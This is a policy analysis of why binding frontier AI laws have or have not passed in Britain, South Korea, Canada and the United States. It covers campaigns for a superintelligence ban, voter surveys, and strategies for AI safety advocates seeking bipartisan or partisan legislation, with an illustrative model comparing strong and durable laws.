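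Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, so the opposition parties can't be blamed for the lack of a frontier AI law. Labour could have passed one without their votes. Agreement between the parties removes one obstacle to a law, but ministers still have to want to pass it.

Keeping an institution takes much less agreement than passing a law. Ministers only have to renew the institute's budget, and companies have little reason to lobby against a body that can't compel them to do anything. To pass a law, legislators have to decide who must comply, what risk is unacceptable and who can halt a release, and each decision creates opponents.

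Ministers may also worry that a law would lead companies to release their models elsewhere first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union, which, unlike the UK, has binding rules.

Narayan told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement. British copyright law lets owners sue a developer that copies their work without a license, but it does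 not ban training, and it does not prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in California.

The government has since turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. On October 19 it tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith reads the amendment much more broadly and thinks ministers could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refused. The Lords were due to take up the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If Smith is right, Britain's first binding powers over frontier developers could come from a cybersecurity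 bill that few voters have heard of.

Burnham may want to go further. On November 30 he told members of the House of Commons that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI". He had just received a letter from the institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models (Byrne 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He has not yet promised a frontier AI bill.

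### The parties and the superintelligence campaign

Only Labour, as the governing party, currently has to set policy, so the other parties' positions are less detailed. The table lists each party's clearest commitments and some politicians who have backed campaigns against superintelligence.

| Party | Position on AI rules | Supporters of the campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Promised binding rules in 2024; opposed a superintelligence ban in September 2026 but says all options remain open | Alex Sobel, John McDonnell, Anneliese Dodds, Lord Browne |
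| Conservatives | Said in government in 2024 that laws would eventually be needed but that it was too early to legislate | Viscount Camrose (a former AI minister), John Whittingdale, Desmond Swayne, Zac Goldsmith |
| Liberal Democrats | Proposed a regulatory framework across all sectors in their 2024 manifesto | Lord Clement-Jones, Floella Benjamin |
| Reform UK | Said little about AI in its 2024 manifesto; pledged in 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act | None prominent |

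Reform UK, a right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, is the hardest to predict. It led most national polls in the second half of 2025. It opposes the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms protect users from harmful material, because it says the law censors speech. The party could make the same complaint about AI rules, as some Republicans did, or attack foreign technology companies, as Josh Hawley does.

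The nonprofit ControlAI has organized most of the parliamentary campaign. Its *Campaign Statement* says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

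In March, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru (a Welsh nationalist party) proposed an amendment that would have created legal powers over catastrophic AI risk. In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support, but the government rejected the ban (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Stan names Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among the signatories but doesn't list everyone, so someone from Reform may also have signed.

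The campaigners have borrowed language from the right. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a supporter of the ban telling colleagues that "we need to take back control", echoing the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. British advocates can appeal to both safety and sovereignty more easily than Americans can, because nearly all the companies they want to restrain are foreign.

Signing a letter requires little of a politician, as does cosponsoring a bill in Congress. Still, few Republicans in Washington have been willing to put their names to anything as strong as a ban.

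### The Climate Change Act as a warning

Britain's climate law had far more support than any of these AI proposals. In the 2005–06 session, 412 of the 646 MPs signed a motion calling for such a law. The Commons then passed the Climate Change Act 2008 by 463 votes to 3. The act set a legally binding target for cutting emissions and created an independent committee to advise on how to meet it. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the target to net-zero emissions by 2050, and the Commons approved the change without a recorded vote.

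In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the Climate Change Act. Theresa May, who had tightened the act's emissions target as Conservative prime minister, called this a catastrophic mistake.

The agreement had lasted 17 years, much longer than the American one. By 2025, energy had become expensive, so critics could blame climate policy for household bills. Reform, a new rival on the right, was also taking votes from the Conservatives while campaigning against net zero. This gave Badenoch a reason to abandon the agreement, even though the 2008 vote had been nearly unanimous.

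The AI institute doesn't cost voters a comparable amount, and most frontier rules wouldn't either. But Reform would exert the same pressure. If Farage decided that AI safety was an excuse for foreign treaties or censorship, the Conservatives might follow, whatever Sunak had believed.

The act does show that a law is harder to undo than an institution that depends on ministers. Badenoch can't repeal the act until she wins a majority in Parliament, whereas a new government could close or underfund the AI Security Institute without changing any law.

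### South Korea passed a law and Canada did not

South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024 after he declared martial law. Twelve days later, it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1. Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the presidency in June 2025, and his government brought the act into force in January 2026.

The Korean act requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations to assess and reduce risks, the same threshold as in Utah's failed bill and in Hawley and Blumenthal's. But its penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Much of the act promotes the Korean AI industry. Politicians could vote for it as an economic measure, so the lopsided result is weak evidence that they would accept costly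 safety rules.

In Canada, by contrast, an AI bill failed even though the same party stayed in power. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Critics complained that it left its most important definitions to later regulations. It was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which killed the bill. After Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau, his AI minister said the government would not bring the act back in its old form.

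| Country | Change of power | AI testing institute | Binding rules on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Conservative to Labour, 2024 | Kept and renamed | Promised in 2024, not yet passed |
| South Korea | Conservative to liberal president, 2025 | Kept | In force, with very small fines |
| Canada | New Liberal prime minister, 2025 | Kept | Bill lapsed |
| United States | Democratic to Republican president, 2025 | Kept and renamed | Biden's reporting order revoked; no federal law |

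All four countries kept their institutes, including the United States, where the parties are furthest apart, so the continuity in Britain looks less unusual. Binding rules fared differently in each country, and partisanship explains only the American case well. In Canada, for example, the bill died under the party that wrote it, and the parties had agreed about COVID-19 a few years earlier.

### What voters in other countries want

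Voters are not the obstacle in most of these countries. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents compared two hypothetical regulatory proposals at a time and chose one. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

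People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first (roughly 56% to 44%). That effect was about four times as large as the preference for government over company control, or for international over national rules. People in five of the seven countries favored international rules. Support for them was weakest in the United States, where people had no clear preference, and in China, where they preferred national rules. These are the two countries whose cooperation matters most for a treaty on frontier AI.

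Left-right ideology did not affect support for regulation or preferences about its design. This is encouraging, but the analysis pooled all seven countries, so it could have missed a divide in one of them. The proposals also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might respond differently to a proposed power to halt frontier training.

An earlier German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), did find a political difference. In its June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The statistical model allowed political leanings to influence views on AI but not the reverse, so it can't show which came first. The two studies also measured politics differently, one by ideology and the other by which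 party people intended to vote for. Perhaps German voters had picked up cues from parties during the debate over the EU's AI Act, even though left and right had no deeper disagreement about AI.

### Which explanations travel to the United States

Electoral systems don't explain much of the continuity between governments. Proportional representation is supposed to encourage coalitions and steady policy, but Britain and Canada elect MPs by the same winner-take-all method as the US House, and South Korea fills most of its seats that way. The parliamentary system matters more. It lets a British government pass a law without the opposition's support, and the next government can repeal it the same way. The United States can't adopt that system, but its filibuster and veto make a safety law hard to repeal.

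A permanent civil service probably helped the British institute more. Civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, whereas an American president fills thousands of posts. But the American institute also survived a change of party, so a British-style civil service can't be essential. Congress could provide some of the same continuity by writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's testing role and budget into law. A hostile president might still undermine the center, as happened to the foreign aid agency behind PEPFAR, but would at least be defying a statute.

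British politicians have found it easier to agree because Britain has few frontier companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company, and Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. British politicians can therefore call for limits without threatening many domestic jobs or donors. The same dependence makes binding rules harder to enforce, because a company could withhold its models. The United States can't copy the conditions that help British politicians agree, but it can enforce rules more easily because leading developers can't easily abandon their home market.

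Low public attention to AI also helped, at least at first. Sunak founded the institute before most voters had an opinion on frontier AI, and the Commons chamber did not hold its first debate on regulating advanced AI until November 19, 2026, when the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led it (Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Voters are starting to pay attention in Britain, and they already do in the United States, where AI featured in an election.

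American advocates can still copy the British method of adding AI powers to a bill on a less contentious subject. The nearest equivalent in Congress is the annual defense bill, which members of both parties want to pass. A requirement to report serious AI security incidents would fit there more naturally than a power to block a model. But opponents can then say that the government avoided scrutiny, as Smith did about the cyber bill. That complaint would be more damaging in Washington, where many Republicans already suspect that AI safety rules hide another agenda.

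## Whether to stay between the parties or take a side

American AI safety advocates disagree about whether they can still avoid a partisan fight in Congress, and some doubt that they should try. One way to avoid it would be to attach AI rules to the annual defense bill.

### Four strategies

The most cautious advocates want AI safety to remain a single issue with champions in both parties. Jeffrey Heninger's most important advice in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* is to form alliances with people and institutions on both sides. He says activists should keep trying even after a split begins, as environmentalists could have done with conservative think tanks in the mid-1990s. He also warns against taking on allies' unrelated causes, because fewer people will agree with a movement about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than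 with one about the environment alone.

Some AI safety advocates apply this rule to their own conduct. They imagine an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform. Her views on zoning might be correct, but people would wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. On this view, advocates should argue about AI rules and treaties, because their goal requires it, but keep their other political opinions to themselves.

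A second strategy is to make laws quietly. In the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that Congress often passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't watching, a pattern they call "Secret Congress". A famous and popular law helps the president, so the other party has a reason to block it, but nobody sees an obscure law as a presidential victory. In late 2020, for example, Congress approved $35 billion for clean-energy research in a bill that few people thought of as a climate bill. Bazelon and Yglesias advise activists to educate congressional staff instead of building a mass membership.

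In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht added reasons specific to AI for not building a popular movement. Leicht argued that the most useful rules change as the technology does, but a movement can't easily change its demands. If one had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its central demand would already have been unworkable. A movement also couldn't see whether it had lowered the risk of extinction, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths. Leicht expected such a movement to drift toward jobs, the environment and general hostility to technology companies.

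The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, takes nearly the opposite view. Lovely argues that when an issue is popular, a partisan who embraces it gains support without making the issue look worse. In Lovely's view, President Trump has more power than anyone to slow frontier AI development but will resist anything he expects to hurt the stock market. Changing his position would take enormous public pressure, and partisans have many of the largest audiences. Lovely would support groups on both the right and the left, and expects few of them to refuse money from a donor who also funds the other side.

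Some critics on AI safety forums want the movement to join the left outright. They think its distance from the left has hurt it, because people who lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives went to work for the companies now racing to build advanced AI. These critics also fear that AI will give a few people dictatorial power before it threatens everyone. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stops short of a full alliance but recommends working with unions, churches and No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, Alex McCoy, then head of the left-wing coalition at Humans First, says good arguments will never match the industry's money unless safety advocates have allies with power of their own.

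A particular weakness of an alliance with the left is that many people on the left think AI is mostly hype, so they have little reason to fear losing control of it. Bernie Sanders is a prominent exception.

### Can advocates still avoid attention?

It may be too late to legislate quietly on AI as a whole. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that by October, Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for 2028. In exit polls the next month, voters said that AI and data centers had influenced their choice. Congress can still quietly pass narrow provisions, such as money for testing research, much as it has funded other protections against catastrophe that get little public attention.

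The parties can still agree on prominent issues, however. Daniel Stid credits the "secret" Congress with several well-publicized laws of 2021 and 2022, including the $1.2 trillion infrastructure act and the Respect for Marriage Act. In 2020 a divided Congress also approved more than $3 trillion in COVID-19 aid. The public was paying close attention to all of these, so low salience can't be necessary for a bipartisan law, though it probably helps.

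Attention doesn't produce agreement by itself either. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that lawmakers were under growing pressure after the September warnings about existential risk, but there was little agreement on what to do.

The Secret Congress theory makes an exception for loud partisan campaigns that produce landslide victories. Democrats have just won a landslide, but they still need Republican votes. The theory also suggests that if Democrats plan to run on AI in 2028, they may not want Trump to sign a popular AI law and take the credit.

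Leicht's warning about movements has been partly right. Humans First turned to protesting against data centers, and critics accused it of being a front for donors. Leicht also feared that such accusations would discredit the public's existing support for AI rules, but public support for more regulation rose during 2026. The accusations may still have influenced officials in the Trump administration.

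### Does one party's support repel the other?

Lovely gives four examples of partisans helping a popular cause. If Lovely is right, much of the effort to keep AI safety bipartisan is unnecessary, so the examples are worth checking.

The first is tariffs, where Trump retreated in the face of intense partisan criticism. Markets seem to have mattered more in April 2025, when he suspended many of his new tariffs after stocks and bonds fell sharply. Lovely's argument better fits what happened that November, when Trump exempted beef, coffee and other foods days after Democrats won several elections by campaigning on the cost of living.

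Trump also scaled back the deployment of federal immigration agents in Minneapolis, but after agents had killed two residents and some Republicans had joined Democrats in criticizing the operation. In both cases he was ending a policy of his own that was causing visible harm. It is harder to persuade him to sign a new law against a harm that hasn't happened yet.

Lovely's third example is President Biden, who did not loosen border policy in response to Republican attacks. Biden restricted asylum in June 2024. Four months earlier, most Senate Republicans had blocked a border bill that a Republican colleague had negotiated, after Trump urged them to reject it. Biden therefore tightened policy under Republican pressure, but the party's interest in keeping the border as an election issue helped prevent a law.

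Finally, when Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read license plates for the police, many right-wing users said online that they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. This is weak evidence, because people who already opposed the cameras are the most likely to post such comments, while anyone who came to like the cameras because Sanders opposed them would probably say nothing.

Lovely's general claim is that a partisan's support won't make a popular issue less popular, and that popularity will move politicians. The 2013 push for background checks on gun buyers fits the first idea but not the second. About nine in ten Americans, including most Republicans, supported the checks even though President Obama was campaigning for them. Yet a bill with one lead sponsor from each party got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

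Merkley and Stecula's finding that Democratic messages on climate provoked a Republican backlash is evidence against the first idea. But they studied an issue on which Republicans heard little from their own leaders, and Republican voters have already heard warnings about AI from Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon. Lovely could therefore be right about AI as long as prominent Republicans keep giving such warnings. That is a reason to keep recruiting them, which Lovely also favors.

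### Did partisanship help environmentalists?

In research for AI Impacts, Heninger examined whether becoming partisan had made environmentalism more effective. In 1990 more than 70% of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years Republican support fell steeply and Democratic support hardly changed, so overall support fell. Books also mentioned pollution, acid rain and deforestation less often after the early 1990s, which counts against the idea that partisan conflict keeps public attention on an issue. However, mentions of climate change grew again from the mid-2000s.

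Legislation followed a similar pattern. Heninger counted far more major environmental laws and amendments from the 1960s through the 1980s than later. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it did not approve four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

The decline in laws probably overstates the effect of partisanship. Congress had already passed the basic laws on air and water, and it now puts more into each bill. According to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, Congress passes fewer separate laws than it used to, but about as many pages of legislation. The rejected treaties are better evidence of that effect, because Congress can't include a treaty in a larger bill.

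Defenders of partisanship reply that a committed party offers more than votes in Congress. Its governors sign state laws, its appointees use the powers agencies already have, and its donors fund advocacy groups while it is out of office. A policy that both parties mildly support may get none of this. Democrats passed the country's largest climate law by themselves, but only about thirty years after the issue began to divide the parties.

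### How Congress passes most laws

Few American laws pass with only one party's votes. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee identified 254 priorities of the majority parties in Congress over about 30 years. Only 10 (4%) were clear successes without support from the minority party and its top leaders, according to the University of Maryland. By the Miller Center's count, more than 80% of all laws enacted since 2012 had the support of majorities of both parties, and 64% of the important ones had the support of most of the minority party.

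The 80% figure counts only bills that passed, so it doesn't mean that a bipartisan bill is likely to pass. The 4% figure is more useful to an advocate because it includes failures. It shows that parties rarely get what they want on their own, even when they control Congress.

Curry and Lee also cast doubt on winning over exactly four Republican senators. In Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government*, they write that a majority will probably find it impossible to bargain for only the votes it needs from the other party, and that bills generally pass with large bipartisan majorities or not at all. Shakeel Hashim is more optimistic about this Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), he expects the scale of the Republican defeat to embolden senators to defy Trump, and expects AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

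Bipartisanship also seems to help individual politicians. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) scored members of Congress from 1973 to 2016 on how far their bills advanced. An increase of about 19 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the share of a member's cosponsors who came from the other party went with a score 6% to 8% higher. The benefit peaked when about half the cosponsors came from the other party, and it did not shrink as Congress became more polarized.

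Members of the majority gained more from bipartisan cosponsors than members of the minority did. The study estimates that a House member whose cosponsors went from all one party to an even split would gain about 0.56 points if in the majority and 0.14 if in the minority. Majority members start from higher scores, so the difference is smaller proportionally. Even so, Democratic sponsors of AI bills will still have good reason to seek Republican cosponsors after January 3.

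The researchers compared the same members with themselves over time, so the result can't be explained just by moderates being better at passing laws. But members may find cosponsors in the other party more easily for bills that were going to pass anyway. The score also measures how far a bill advances, not whether it is strong enough to do any good. Laurel Harbridge-Yong herself noted, in Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023), that some legislators benefit from inaction, particularly conservatives who want smaller government. A Republican who wants no AI regulation has little reason to help a Democrat improve a bill.

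Advocates can encourage cooperation by returning favors. Legislators who cosponsored more of the other party's bills attracted more cosponsors from that party for their own bills. A Democrat who wants Republican cosponsors for a frontier AI bill might start by cosponsoring a Republican's bill on another subject.

### How long party-line laws last

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health care law, is the usual example of a party-line law that survived, but two others from the same period show that it isn't typical.

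| Law | Republican votes for it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | None | Senate repeal failed 49–51 in 2017; Congress later removed the penalty for going without insurance |
| Dodd-Frank Act on banks, 2010 | Three in each chamber | Congress loosened some rules in 2018; in 2025 the Trump administration told the consumer agency it created to stop most work |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | None | Congress sharply cut its clean-energy credits in 2025 |

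Millions of people got health insurance through the Affordable Care Act and would have noticed losing it. The clean-energy credits mostly benefited companies, and Republicans who defended the credits still voted for the bill that cut them. A law requiring tests of frontier models would have even fewer defenders, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that the tests prevented.

Such a law would still be hard to repeal. Republicans cut the clean-energy credits with a simple majority in the Senate, using a special procedure for taxes and spending that generally excludes regulation. They would normally need 60 votes to repeal a testing requirement. The more realistic danger is therefore that a hostile president would leave the law in place and appoint someone who doesn't enforce it, as happened with the consumer agency.

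Advocates could prepare for this by including provisions that don't depend on the president, such as one that lets whistleblowers sue companies that punish them. These provisions would protect a bipartisan law too, since a later president might dislike it just as much.

### A strong law or a lasting one?

Suppose advocates can pursue either a strong law backed by one party or a weaker law backed by both. All the numbers are invented. The strong law has a 30% chance of passing and would remove 10 units of risk a year while in force. The weaker law has a 60% chance of passing and would remove 4 units a year. After every four years, there is a 50% chance that the government repeals or stops enforcing the strong law, compared with 10% for the weaker law.

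expected benefit = chance of passing × units of risk removed per year × expected years in force

The strong law would be in force for all of the first four years and, on average, two of the next four, for a total of six years out of eight. Its expected benefit is 30% × 10 × 6 = 18 units. The last row of the table shows the case where the strong law has to wait two years for a new president.

| | First 2 years | First 4 years | First 8 years | First 12 years |
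|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker law, both parties | 4.8 | 9.6 | 18.2 | 26.0 |
| Strong law, one party | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Strong law, one party, two years later | 0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 19.5 |

If both laws could start now, someone who expected dangerous systems within four years should prefer the strong one, because it wouldn't matter much whether a later government repealed it. The two would be about equal over eight years, and the weaker law would be better over twelve. If the strong law were as durable as the weaker one, it would be better over any period. The strong law would also be better if the weaker one did very little. For example, a disclosure rule worth 1 unit a year would provide only 6.5 units over twelve years.

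But Democrats can't pass a law alone while Trump can veto it, so the last row is closer to their real position. With the delay, the weaker law does better over every period in the table, and its relative advantage is largest over the shortest one. As of December 2026, then, a short deadline is a reason to seek Republican votes, though it would normally be a reason to ignore durability and take a side. Advocates who expect dangerous systems before 2029 need either Trump's signature or action by his administration. Joining the left outright would help mainly under a Democratic president. Lovely's strategy at least targets the sitting president, though anything Trump did by executive order could end with his term.

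AI safety groups faced a similar choice in June over Trahan and Obernolte's draft, which offered audits in exchange for preemption. Leicht recounts in *The Flood* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan over preemption. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thought the draft's safety gains were real. But the groups had allied with unions, populists and child-safety campaigners, most of whom would never have traded state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. The groups also expected a better offer if they waited.

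So far, waiting has led to a stronger bill with less Republican support. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) calls the requirements in the summer's FRONTIER Act "table stakes". The revised version would go further, for example by putting independent evaluators inside the largest developers, but Obernolte is no longer on the bill. Leicht proposes funding many separate safety groups, so that each faction in Congress can hear the case from people it trusts and one group's alliances don't bind the rest.

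Advocates may not have to choose between the two laws in the example, because Congress could pass the weaker one in 2027 and the strong one in 2029. Passing the weaker law might reduce the pressure for the strong one, but if it cut the strong law's chance of passing from 30% to 20%, the loss over eight years would be at most 5 units, compared with the 18 that the weaker law provides. This assumes that the weaker law leaves state rules alone. If it overrode them, as the June draft would have done, advocates would have to subtract from its benefit whatever protection California's and New York's laws already provide.
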